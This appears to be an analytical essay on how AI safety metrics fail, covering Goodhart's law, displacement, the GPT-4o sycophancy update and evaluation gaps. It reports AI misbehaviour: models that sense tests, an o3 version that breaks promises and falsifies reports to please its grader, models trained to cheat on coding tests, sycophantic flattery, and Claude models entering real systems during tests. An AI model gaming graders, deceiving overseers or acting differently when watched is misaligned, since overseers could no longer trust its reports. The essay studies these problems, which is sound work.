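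Simulated deployment helps here because its prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This may be harder to achieve for agents, because the evaluator also has to imitate files, websites and tools, and any of them could reveal that the task is a test. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore report how often each one suspected a test, next to its score. If the rates are very different, one model may look safer only because it suspected a test more often.

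## What happens when developers are rewarded for a score

Suppose a ten-minute flattery test does predict dependence, and an AI company starts paying its engineers a bonus for improving the score. One risk is displacement, where the engineers stop interviewing lonely users and work on flattery instead. Flattery falls and the score correctly shows it, but nobody is working on the harms the test leaves out. The other risk is Goodhart's law, where the score improves but the flattery continues. For example, the engineers may notice that the grader looks for words of praise, and train the chatbot to stop calling ideas brilliant while it still agrees with everything users say.

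Either problem can occur without the other. A valid test can still draw people away from everything it doesn't cover, and engineers can game a bad test even if they have no other work to neglect. The company can check for displacement in its staff's timesheets. To check for Goodhart's law, it can give the chatbot a new flattery test on which nobody was paid to raise the score. Displacement can happen even without a bonus, since researchers may all turn to whatever benchmark their colleagues are using.

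### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, where banks could respond to a target by inventing financial assets that it didn't cover. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law resembles Goodhart's, but its claim about social processes is broad enough to include displacement.

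The Vietnam body count began as a reform. Earlier estimates of enemy dead were implausibly large and impossible to check, so the army started counting only the bodies left on the battlefield. Once commanders judged units by the count, having bodies to count became a goal in itself and competed with older goals such as controlling territory.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking its goal. The mildest is selection for luck. If a score equals true quality plus random noise, the system with the best score is probably both good and lucky. When true quality and noise vary equally, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, but in their simple model the highest scorer is still the best choice, so a buyer can choose by score but should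 expect the winner's true quality to be lower than its score.

The other three can do more damage. A relationship that holds for ordinary scores may fail at extreme ones. A chatbot that refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests is probably safer than one that refuses 80 percent, but a chatbot that refuses all of them may also be turning away nurses who ask about overdoses. Someone may also improve the score without advancing the goal, as when the heart drugs in CAST suppressed extra beats without repairing the heart. Finally, other people may exploit the measure for their own ends. According to a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A regulator who rewards companies for a benchmark score should worry most about this last problem, because the companies have a reason to look for gaps in the benchmark.

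### The multitask model

Economists have studied displacement mainly among employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared a form of displacement in which teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests. There was also a case of Goodhart's law in Greenville, South Carolina, in 1989, when a geography teacher was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

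The model deals with displacement. Applied to an AI company, it has four steps:

1. A safety engineer divides effort between a scored harm, such as jailbreaks, and an unscored one, such as dependence. The company can't observe effort. It sees only a jailbreak score, which reflects the effort on jailbreaks plus some noise.
2. The company pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each point of the score.
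3. The engineer adds effort to each task until one more unit is no longer worth the trouble. A unit of work on jailbreaks earns α, and a unit on dependence earns nothing.
4. The company foresees this and chooses α to maximise the value of the work, minus the cost of the engineer's effort and the cost of making an engineer who dislikes risk depend on a noisy score.

In the extreme case, an hour of work is equally tiring whichever harm an engineer spends it on. Any bonus for the jailbreak score then leads engineers to spend all their time on jailbreaks. If the company can't do without the work on dependence, it should pay no bonus, even if the jailbreak score is perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder whose customer can measure punctuality but not care or courtesy. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and let their employer direct it. If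 engineers worked only for bonuses, they would do nothing about either harm on a fixed wage.

Effort is usually only partly interchangeable. In that case, the best bonus is:

α = (B₁ − d × B₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × c)

B₁ is the value to the company of one more unit of work on the scored harm, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on the unscored harm. The displacement rate, d, is how much work on the unscored harm the engineer drops for each extra unit on the scored one. In the denominator, r is the engineer's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the score, and c is the rise in the bonus needed to get one more unit of scored work.

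Suppose the score has no noise, so the denominator is 1, and a unit of work is worth 3 on jailbreaks and 4 on dependence. Without displacement, the best bonus is 3. If each extra unit on jailbreaks draws half a unit away from dependence, the best bonus falls to 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If the displacement rate, d, is 0.75, the best bonus is zero. But d can be negative. For example, the engineer might build a tool that simulates users for the jailbreak tests and also makes dependence easier to study. If each unit on jailbreaks then leads to an extra half unit on dependence, the best bonus rises to 5. Whether a company should reward a score therefore depends on how the rest of the engineer's work responds as well as on how good the score is, and making the jailbreak test more accurate would not reduce d.

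Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence from business. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where they found it hard to measure what each salesperson sold. Managers of chain-owned fast-food outlets typically received no explicit bonus, while franchisees running nearly identical outlets kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties. These patterns fit the model, but other theories could also explain them, and none of the evidence comes from research laboratories.

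A manager can pay safety engineers a flat salary, but nobody can do the same for an AI company, whose income depends on customers and investors. If customers choose chatbots by a published safety grade, the company earns more when its grade rises, however its engineers are paid.

### Dividing ten units of effort

A small example shows how much harm reduction might be lost to displacement. Suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide, putting m into reducing a scored harm and u into reducing an unscored one, and that the total harm removed is √m + √u. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first unit of effort on either harm removes 1, while the fourth removes about 0.27.

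| Effort on the scored harm | Effort on the unscored harm | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split of the ten units removes the most harm. If the company rewards only the score and all ten units go to the scored harm, it removes 29 percent less. Most of that loss comes from the last unit moved. Moving the first two units reduces the harm removed by about 2 percent, while moving the last one reduces it by 21 percent. A company that favors the harms it can score may therefore lose very little, as long as someone keeps working on the rest.

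This depends on the square root, which makes the first unit of effort on a neglected harm very productive. If nobody knows how to reduce dependence, the first unit may achieve nothing, and in that case no progress on dependence would be lost by moving it to jailbreaks. The example fits best when people know some useful first steps, such as interviewing users, but skip them because they aren't rewarded for taking them.

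Rewarding the score may also make people work harder. If all effort goes to the scored harm, the reward would have to double total effort, from 10 units to 20, to match the 4.47 removed by the even split (√20 = 4.47). Feedback from the score could have the same effect by making each unit of effort twice as productive, and the results from automated researchers suggest that gains of this size are possible. But if scored work were twice as productive, the company would do better still by moving only some of its effort to the scored harm. Putting about 6.7 units there and 3.3 into the other harm would remove 5.48.

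The result changes if work on the scored harm also reduces the unscored one. If each unit of effort spent on reducing flattery also reduces dependence as much as s units spent on dependence directly, then spending m units on flattery and u on dependence removes √m + √(u + s × m) of harm. When s is a quarter, putting all the effort into flattery and splitting it evenly both remove 4.74. Once s exceeds about 0.38, putting all of it into flattery removes more harm than any other split. A company could then reward the flattery score alone without reducing the total harm removed.

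A measurable harm can stand in for one that nobody can score only if work to reduce the first also reduces the second. A correlation between the two harms doesn't show that it will, because the work could have no effect on the unscored harm or make it worse, as when toxicity filters also suppressed harmless text about minority groups.

### Optimising a proxy that leaves something out

Displacement in an office is limited because people get bored or feel guilty about neglected work, but an AI system that optimises a score has neither restraint. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens if a system keeps optimising an objective that includes only some of the things people value.

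Their example is a program that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four amounts. Because users have limited attention, the squares of those amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they tell the program to maximise those two.

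Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 2, and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total value of 16. As the program improves revenue and engagement, all four might reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But the program's objective, revenue plus engagement, is only at 10 and can still rise, so the program continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Its objective has risen from 4 to 10 to 14.1, but total value has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

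Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is a general pattern. If the system settles on a final state, everything that its objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Under stronger assumptions, total value eventually falls below any level one cares to name. The main assumptions are:

- The things people value compete for limited resources, so increasing some without limit means reducing others.
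- The objective stays fixed, always favours more of what it includes, and ignores the rest.
- The system pursues the objective as far as it can.
- Going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, for example because each further gain is worth less and costs more.
- At least one of the omitted things can become very bad.

In the worked example, the loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. If they could fall further, the loss could be much greater.

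The theorem is an argument against optimizing one fixed score indefinitely, but not against the first improvements to it, which raised total value in the example. It also wouldn't apply to a harm that developers can reduce without making the others worse. An error gap that they can close with better training photographs may be close to this, because better photographs don't make the software worse at anything else.

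Besides leaving something out, an objective can fail by giving a small reward for a step towards the goal, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the system must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for each moment spent at the intermediate step, the system scores highest by staying there forever. Similarly, a company that rewards staff for reducing harm but also gives them a little credit for every safety test they run might end up with many tests and little reduction in harm.

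Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything that its objective omits. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the designers have to protect a large set of things that they couldn't list. The other is to let people regularly replace the objective or switch the system off. At each update, they choose an objective that targets the things that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Total value then rises, as long as the system moves slowly compared with the people supervising it and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

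Regular updates suit a company better than a perfect list of values, because companies already revise their tests. But this remedy works only if someone notices a harm that has no score, such as a decline in diversity or well-being, and the company listens to that person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One update to ChatGPT shows how easily a company can fail at this. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran the chatbot. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's first account of what followed, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the new version's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on May 2, adds that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced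 negative emotions.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and trains the model to produce higher-scoring replies. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

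Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

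By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't working as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a release when qualitative evidence points to problems with deception or personality, even if the metrics look good.

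One reading is that OpenAI lacked a measure of sycophancy. It had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was already researching emotional reliance, but none of its release tests covered sycophancy. Such a test is not hard to build and might well have stopped the update. On this reading, the episode supports the case for measurement, and the remedy is to add a benchmark for sycophancy.

The other reading is that OpenAI trusted its measures too much. It had a warning before the release and overruled it because the opposing evidence came with numbers. Ford's managers likewise received findings about what small cars meant to people, then dropped them. A sycophancy test would have caught OpenAI's problem, but the next problem may be one that nobody has thought to test for.

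Each reading is correct about part of the episode, but neither covers a problem with the A/B test. The test and the training both relied on whether users liked a reply at the time, so the test was not an independent check. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people would do well with the next group of users too. This is Goodhart's law, and more data of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. OpenAI came close to this diagnosis in its first account, when it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

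The case for trusting the testers is weaker than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about half of all releases, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI also wrote both accounts itself, within days of the event, and described its explanation of the training as an early assessment.

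### Models that aim at the grader

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a signal that happened to favour agreement. The model could have learned to agree without knowing that anyone was rating it. Newer models sometimes seem to know that they are being rated, and they may learn to pursue the rating itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

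Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model that cares about either will behave in the same way. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Their measure was the difference between the copies:

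grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite

A model that follows users will have a negative gap, and one that follows the grader will have a positive gap. The styles differed only in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other strong reason to choose one.

They applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

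The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the figures from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
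|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. It had presumably been acting all along as if the grader wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

This is a deeper problem for measurement than a badly chosen reward. An evaluator who tested the late version while it believed honesty was being graded would find that it kept its promise 91 percent of the time. That figure would be accurate but almost useless for predicting what the model does when it expects a different reward or none. Training it on more honesty tests might not help, because it might learn only to recognise when honesty is rewarded.

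However, the trend comes from a single training run, and OpenAI did not release these versions. The growth was smaller on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain for some pairs of authorities. The tasks were mostly short, and training on the documents could have changed the models in unintended ways. Some support comes from two other models the research group Redwood Research trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

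The study also supports measurement, because it measures something that people could previously only infer from a model's written reasoning. But a company that trained its models to have a small grader gap would be rewarding a score again. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the method will keep working if future models can tell that someone has altered their beliefs. For now, it is probably more useful for detecting problems during training than as a training target.

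### Safeguards and their limits

Defenders of measurement have several replies to these problems. One is to use more than one metric. Soviet planners who judged a nail factory by the weight of its output got large nails, and those who judged it by the number of nails got small ones. A factory that had to meet both targets would have had less room to cheat. Similarly, Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks for each failure so that an agent could not succeed by improving only one.

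Extra metrics help when they have different weaknesses. If two tests are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, averaging them halves the variance of the error. Averaging doesn't correct a flaw that both tests share, as OpenAI found when its training signal and its A/B test both rewarded pleasing the user. However many harms a company scores, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies to whatever it leaves out.

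Another reply is to hide the test items. In a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors earned money for raising pupils' test scores, and an outside evaluator found that they had been teaching the answers, which they couldn't have done without seeing the questions. AILuminate hides its prompts for this reason. But a company can still train on very similar items, and if it may submit again, it learns a little about the test from every published score. A reward-seeking model can do well even on items it has never seen if it can tell what the grader rewards. Hiding the items also does nothing about displacement, because a secret jailbreak test draws staff away from work on dependence just as much as a public one does.

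Weaker rewards deal with displacement more directly. A company can pay its safety staff a salary with no bonus for scores, or give user ratings less weight in training, but it then loses some of the effort or feedback that made the score attractive. To keep more of it, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs by how easy they are to measure. One team would work on jailbreaks and other scored harms and receive strong rewards. A second team would work on dependence and other unscored harms for a fixed salary. This works only if the tasks can be separated and the second team's budget is secure. Otherwise the same displacement occurs when an executive compares the teams and sets their budgets, because only the first team can show rising scores.

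The last safeguard is to let people stop a release even when no measurement supports their concern. It is the only one of the four that can catch a harm nobody has thought of measuring. But it relies on the kind of expert impression that did poorly against simple rules in the research by Meehl and Dawes, and false alarms could be common. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious problem that no test covers, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings would be correct, and a company that cancelled an update after every warning would lose almost five good ones for each bad one it stopped.

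Few companies would let testers veto releases for long, and a veto that managers routinely override protects nobody. A warning could instead trigger a short delay while the testers try to explain what is bothering them and someone builds a quick test for it. In April 2025, a week might have been enough for testers to get from "slightly off" to "it agrees with everything". If the testers are still uneasy and nobody can turn their concern into a test, someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release date should decide whether to release. The company should also record each warning and what happened afterwards, so that it can learn how far to trust its testers.

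## When a missing number is read as a missing harm

An institution can reach the later steps of the McNamara fallacy even if nobody in it believes that unmeasured harms are unimportant. If its procedures call for numbers, whatever has no number tends to be left out of the decision. Bueno de Mesquita describes how this happens in American environmental regulation.

### The diseases in the appendix

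A White House office reviews the major rules that US federal agencies propose, and it can in effect veto a rule if it finds the cost-benefit analysis inadequate. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies a contaminant, its reports often contain two lists of diseases. For each disease on the first list, the agency can estimate how much a change in the contaminant would change people's risk and how much the disease costs, usually based on deaths and medical bills. The second list contains diseases that the contaminant probably also makes more common, but for which the agency lacks at least one of those estimates. The agency includes only the first list in the cost-benefit calculation and puts the second in an appendix of qualitative concerns, which people rarely discuss again.

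Leaving a benefit out of a sum has the same effect as entering a zero, even though nobody at the agency has denied that the diseases in the appendix exist. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents $80 million of disease on the first list and $50 million on the second. The sum shows a loss of $20 million, so a reviewer who looks only at the sum will reject a rule that would produce a net gain of $30 million.

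The effect also reaches decisions about which rules to propose. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who once headed policy at the EPA, wrote that as soon as staff think of a rule, they start asking whether the White House will allow it. If most of a rule's benefits are on the second list, staff have little reason to propose it, and if they don't, those benefits aren't recorded even in an appendix.

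Bueno de Mesquita cites the EPA's 2001 limit on arsenic in drinking water, which people often use as an example of a bad rule. The agency put the cost at roughly $180 million to $206 million a year, and the benefits it could price, from fewer bladder and lung cancers, at $140 million to $198 million. It also listed reductions in other cancers, heart disease and diabetes, which it could not price. The rule survived anyway, partly because the Safe Drinking Water Act told the agency to consider benefits it could not quantify. So a legal duty to consider such benefits can work, even if later arguments about the rule are mostly about the costs and benefits that were priced.

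Regulators can also fill a gap with an arbitrary number, as in Yankelovich's second step. A person who would accept 90 cents today instead of a dollar next year discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a year. Policy analysts apply the same method to people who have not been born, because otherwise the benefits to endless future generations would outweigh everything else in every calculation. At that rate, saving a billion people in 200 years, with each life valued at $7 million, is worth just under $5 million today, so a $10 million programme to save them would fail a cost-benefit test. At 3 percent a year, a rate that US agencies have also used, the same billion lives are worth about $19 trillion. The choice of discount rate can therefore decide the result, even though the rate isn't evidence about how much those lives matter.

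Bueno de Mesquita nonetheless concedes that a system with less quantification would "almost surely" have more wasteful or ineffective rules, and that the present one may be worth its drawbacks. If an agency could justify any rule by pointing to harms that nobody can measure, reviewers would have no way to stop the bad ones. A regulator that delayed every chatbot over every unmeasured worry would have the same problem. The case for measurement therefore holds despite the example, but only if someone with power over the decision has to read the second list.

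### What AI evaluations leave blank

No single office reviews AI systems this way, but the people who evaluate them also have a first list. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks being tested. Of these, 170 (81 percent) test for predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 test for new versions of such risks, often by having a program rewrite the prompts until one works. Five cover problems that researchers elsewhere have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, such as how a system performs on data unlike its training data. Only two test for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

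The 81 percent figure is partly a matter of definition, because nobody can write a fixed list of test items for a risk they haven't thought of. The problem arises when readers assume a good score covers more than it does. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34 percent) "explicitly specify the risks they uncover". Yu and colleagues give that figure while arguing that every benchmark should have a section on its limitations, and their examples are mostly weaknesses such as contaminated data, so it is not entirely clear what they counted. Either way, most benchmarks do little to help a buyer work out what a good score doesn't cover.

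Measures of AI ethics are concentrated differently, on a few principles. In *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) matched 791 measures from 257 papers to eleven ethical principles. About 90 percent of the measures concern just four: fairness (367 measures), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84). The other seven principles, which include dignity, autonomy, responsibility and sustainability, have 79 measures in total.

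These counts don't measure how much researchers have neglected dignity. Fairness may have 367 measures because people disagree about what it means, and one good measure of dignity would be more useful than fifty bad ones. The search also covered mainly computing papers from 2017 to August 2023, so it missed most research on modern chatbots, as well as interview studies published elsewhere. But the gaps do occur where measurement is harder. Most of the measures assess a model or its output, which researchers can test without users, while every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy assesses how people interact with a system. Some come close to measuring dependence, for example by recording how often people accept an AI's suggestions in an experiment, but they don't show whether people have lost the habit of deciding alone.

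Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had linked a measurement of one component, such as a model, to harm that users later experienced. Only 27 percent of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. A company can therefore report a figure for bias without anyone knowing how much harm it implies or what figure would be unacceptable.

### Who reports on social impact

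Even where a measure exists, a developer may not report a result. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers said about seven kinds of social impact when they released a model. They collected 186 release reports, along with 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. Annotators scored the detail on each kind of impact from 0 to 3:

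- 0 if the source reported no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2 for a concrete result without much explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly

The scoring was fairly consistent, with two annotators giving the same score to 85 percent of the 390 items they both scored. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference because developers received a zero for each subject they didn't report on, while outside evaluations that were never done weren't counted. The outside average shows that these evaluations are usually detailed when they exist. The two columns below better show what is missing.

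| Kind of impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Outside evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

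Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for hate speech, but only the developer knows what it paid the people who labelled its data. The scores also measure how much a source discloses, not how good its evaluation was, so a detailed report of a poor test can still get a 3.

Some numbers are missing because companies prefer not to publish them, and better measurement would not fill those gaps. Developers can estimate the energy that training a model consumes, and many of them used to report it. The average score for environmental reporting fell from about 2 in mid-2022 to about 0.2 in 2025. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies "just don't report anything" because they don't want to look bad. Another said that developers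 often run evaluations only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the decline.

The annotators had agreed to give a zero to any document that openly stated that the developer had not carried out an evaluation, but they found no such document. A reader who finds nothing about privacy in a release report therefore can't tell whether the developer found no problem, found one and didn't report it, or never looked.

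### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

These gaps will affect what governments do if they wait for evidence before acting. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They asked for a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk beyond existing technology, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan for which policy to adopt under which conditions. The case for their standard resembles Bueno de Mesquita's concession, because a strict rule against a harm that never appears still imposes costs.

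Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that postponing rules on transparency and accountability because they are "not evidence-based" is "counterproductive". One reason they give is that some harms are easier to study than others, so the evidence that reaches policymakers overrepresents the easy ones. Policymakers who act only on that evidence will neglect the harms that are harder to study. As one example, they contrast open prejudice in language models, which developers can find and train away, with the covert prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found.

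A similar point applies to harms that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Those nine successes could not, on their own, rule out a failure rate as high as 28 percent, because a shuttle that unreliable would still have about a 5 percent chance of nine successful flights in a row.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen goals,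 including registering the largest models, assessing risks independently, monitoring models after release, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents.

They also point out that the opposing article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies, and that a note added later said only that some affiliations were unlisted. Readers should know this, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

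The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Bommasani's group set a high standard only for highly committal policy, and few people would describe a duty to register a model that way. The group's later statements are even closer to Casper and colleagues' position. In a July 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a slightly larger group wrote that policy should "accelerate evidence generation", and proposed encouraging tests before release, increasing transparency, protecting outside researchers and monitoring harms after release. Bommasani also helped write a report on AI policy for the governor of California, which counted predictions and simulations as evidence alongside observed harms. Casper has worked on gathering evidence, including by co-writing the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that most developers of AI agents share little information about safety or social impact.

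Process rules may not produce evidence about some harms either. All fifteen goals are "risk-agnostic", meaning that they don't specify which risks a developer must examine. A company that has to publish a risk assessment could fill it with benchmarks and say nothing about dependence, and the interviews suggest that many would. Monitoring after release is probably the most useful of the fifteen goals for detecting dependence, but only if the rule requires someone to follow users for months. Casper and colleagues are right that a lack of evidence is a reason to collect some, but a general duty to report will tend to produce more of the evidence that is already easiest to get.

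### Can a number describe an injustice?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and member of Bommasani's group, had already made a more basic objection to relying on numbers. In a 2022 lecture at Princeton, "The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination", he argued that quantitative methods currently serve mainly to justify the status quo and "do more harm than good". His objection applies even when researchers have plenty of data.

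The argument is partly about the burden of proof. In a standard statistical test, the researcher assumes that an institution treats two groups alike unless the data strongly contradict this, so weak data favour the institution. Narayanan also objected to datasets that capture a single moment, since discrimination can build up over many decisions.

The two problems make each other worse. Suppose a company promotes 50 percent of eligible men and 47.5 percent of equally qualified women at each of five levels. Women's chance of passing all five levels is about 23 percent lower than men's. But a researcher who studies one level, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. If the company commissioned five honest studies of this size, most would probably report no significant difference. A reliable test would need about 6,300 people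 of each sex, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two versions of a chatbot.

Rediet Abebe and colleagues gave a more hopeful account in "Roles for Computing in Social Change" (2020). They describe four ways computing can help people who want to change society. It can diagnose a problem by measuring it, as *Gender Shades* did. It can force institutions to state their goals and criteria precisely enough for others to object. It can show that something is technically impossible, and it can draw new attention to an old injustice.

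In the third role, experts can sometimes help most by refusing to supply a number. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wanted software to predict from online posts and other data whether a visitor would contribute to society or commit a crime. More than fifty experts wrote that no computational method could do this reliably, and the agency later dropped the plan. Abebe and colleagues also warn against confusing a diagnosis with a treatment, as the arrest of Robert Williams illustrates.

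Which side is right depends largely on the circumstances. *Gender Shades* worked because the gap was very large, it appeared in a single decision, and outsiders could collect the data. Narayanan's objection is strongest when each gap is small but adds up over many decisions, and the accused institution holds the data. Even *Gender Shades* left something out, because it labelled every face male or female. Reuel and colleagues point out that bias tests erase non-binary people when they use only two gender categories. Software could get a perfect score on such a test and still misclassify them.

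An evaluator can deal with part of Narayanan's objection by moving the burden of proof so that unclear data count against the company. Suppose one of the five studies finds that women's promotion rate was 2.5 points lower than men's, plus or minus about 4.4 points. Under the usual test, the company can report that it found no significant difference. But if it had to show that the gap was smaller than 2 points, it would fail, because the same data are compatible with a gap of almost 7 points.

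### No harm found and harm ruled out

AI companies face the same ambiguity when they search their systems for dangerous behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it.

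Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the first search, mainly because it covers far more transcripts. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. A random sample of 3,000 conversations with no failures therefore makes a rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely. But the rule applies only to the group from which the sample came, so even a perfect reading of the first 141,000 transcripts would have told Anthropic nothing about the set it had left out.

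A search must also be able to detect what it is meant to find. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a test finds nothing. If the test would catch 90 percent of such flaws, the chance that the model is flawed falls to about 1 percent. If it would catch only 20 percent, the chance is still about 8 percent. A safety report would record both results as "no flaw found", so readers also need to know the test's detection rate.

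Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, had to deal with this problem for misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The report argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports this with four claims, each of which is weaker than the conclusion:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
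- Experience with training designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that produced these models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The company's alignment assessment suggests that it is unlikely.

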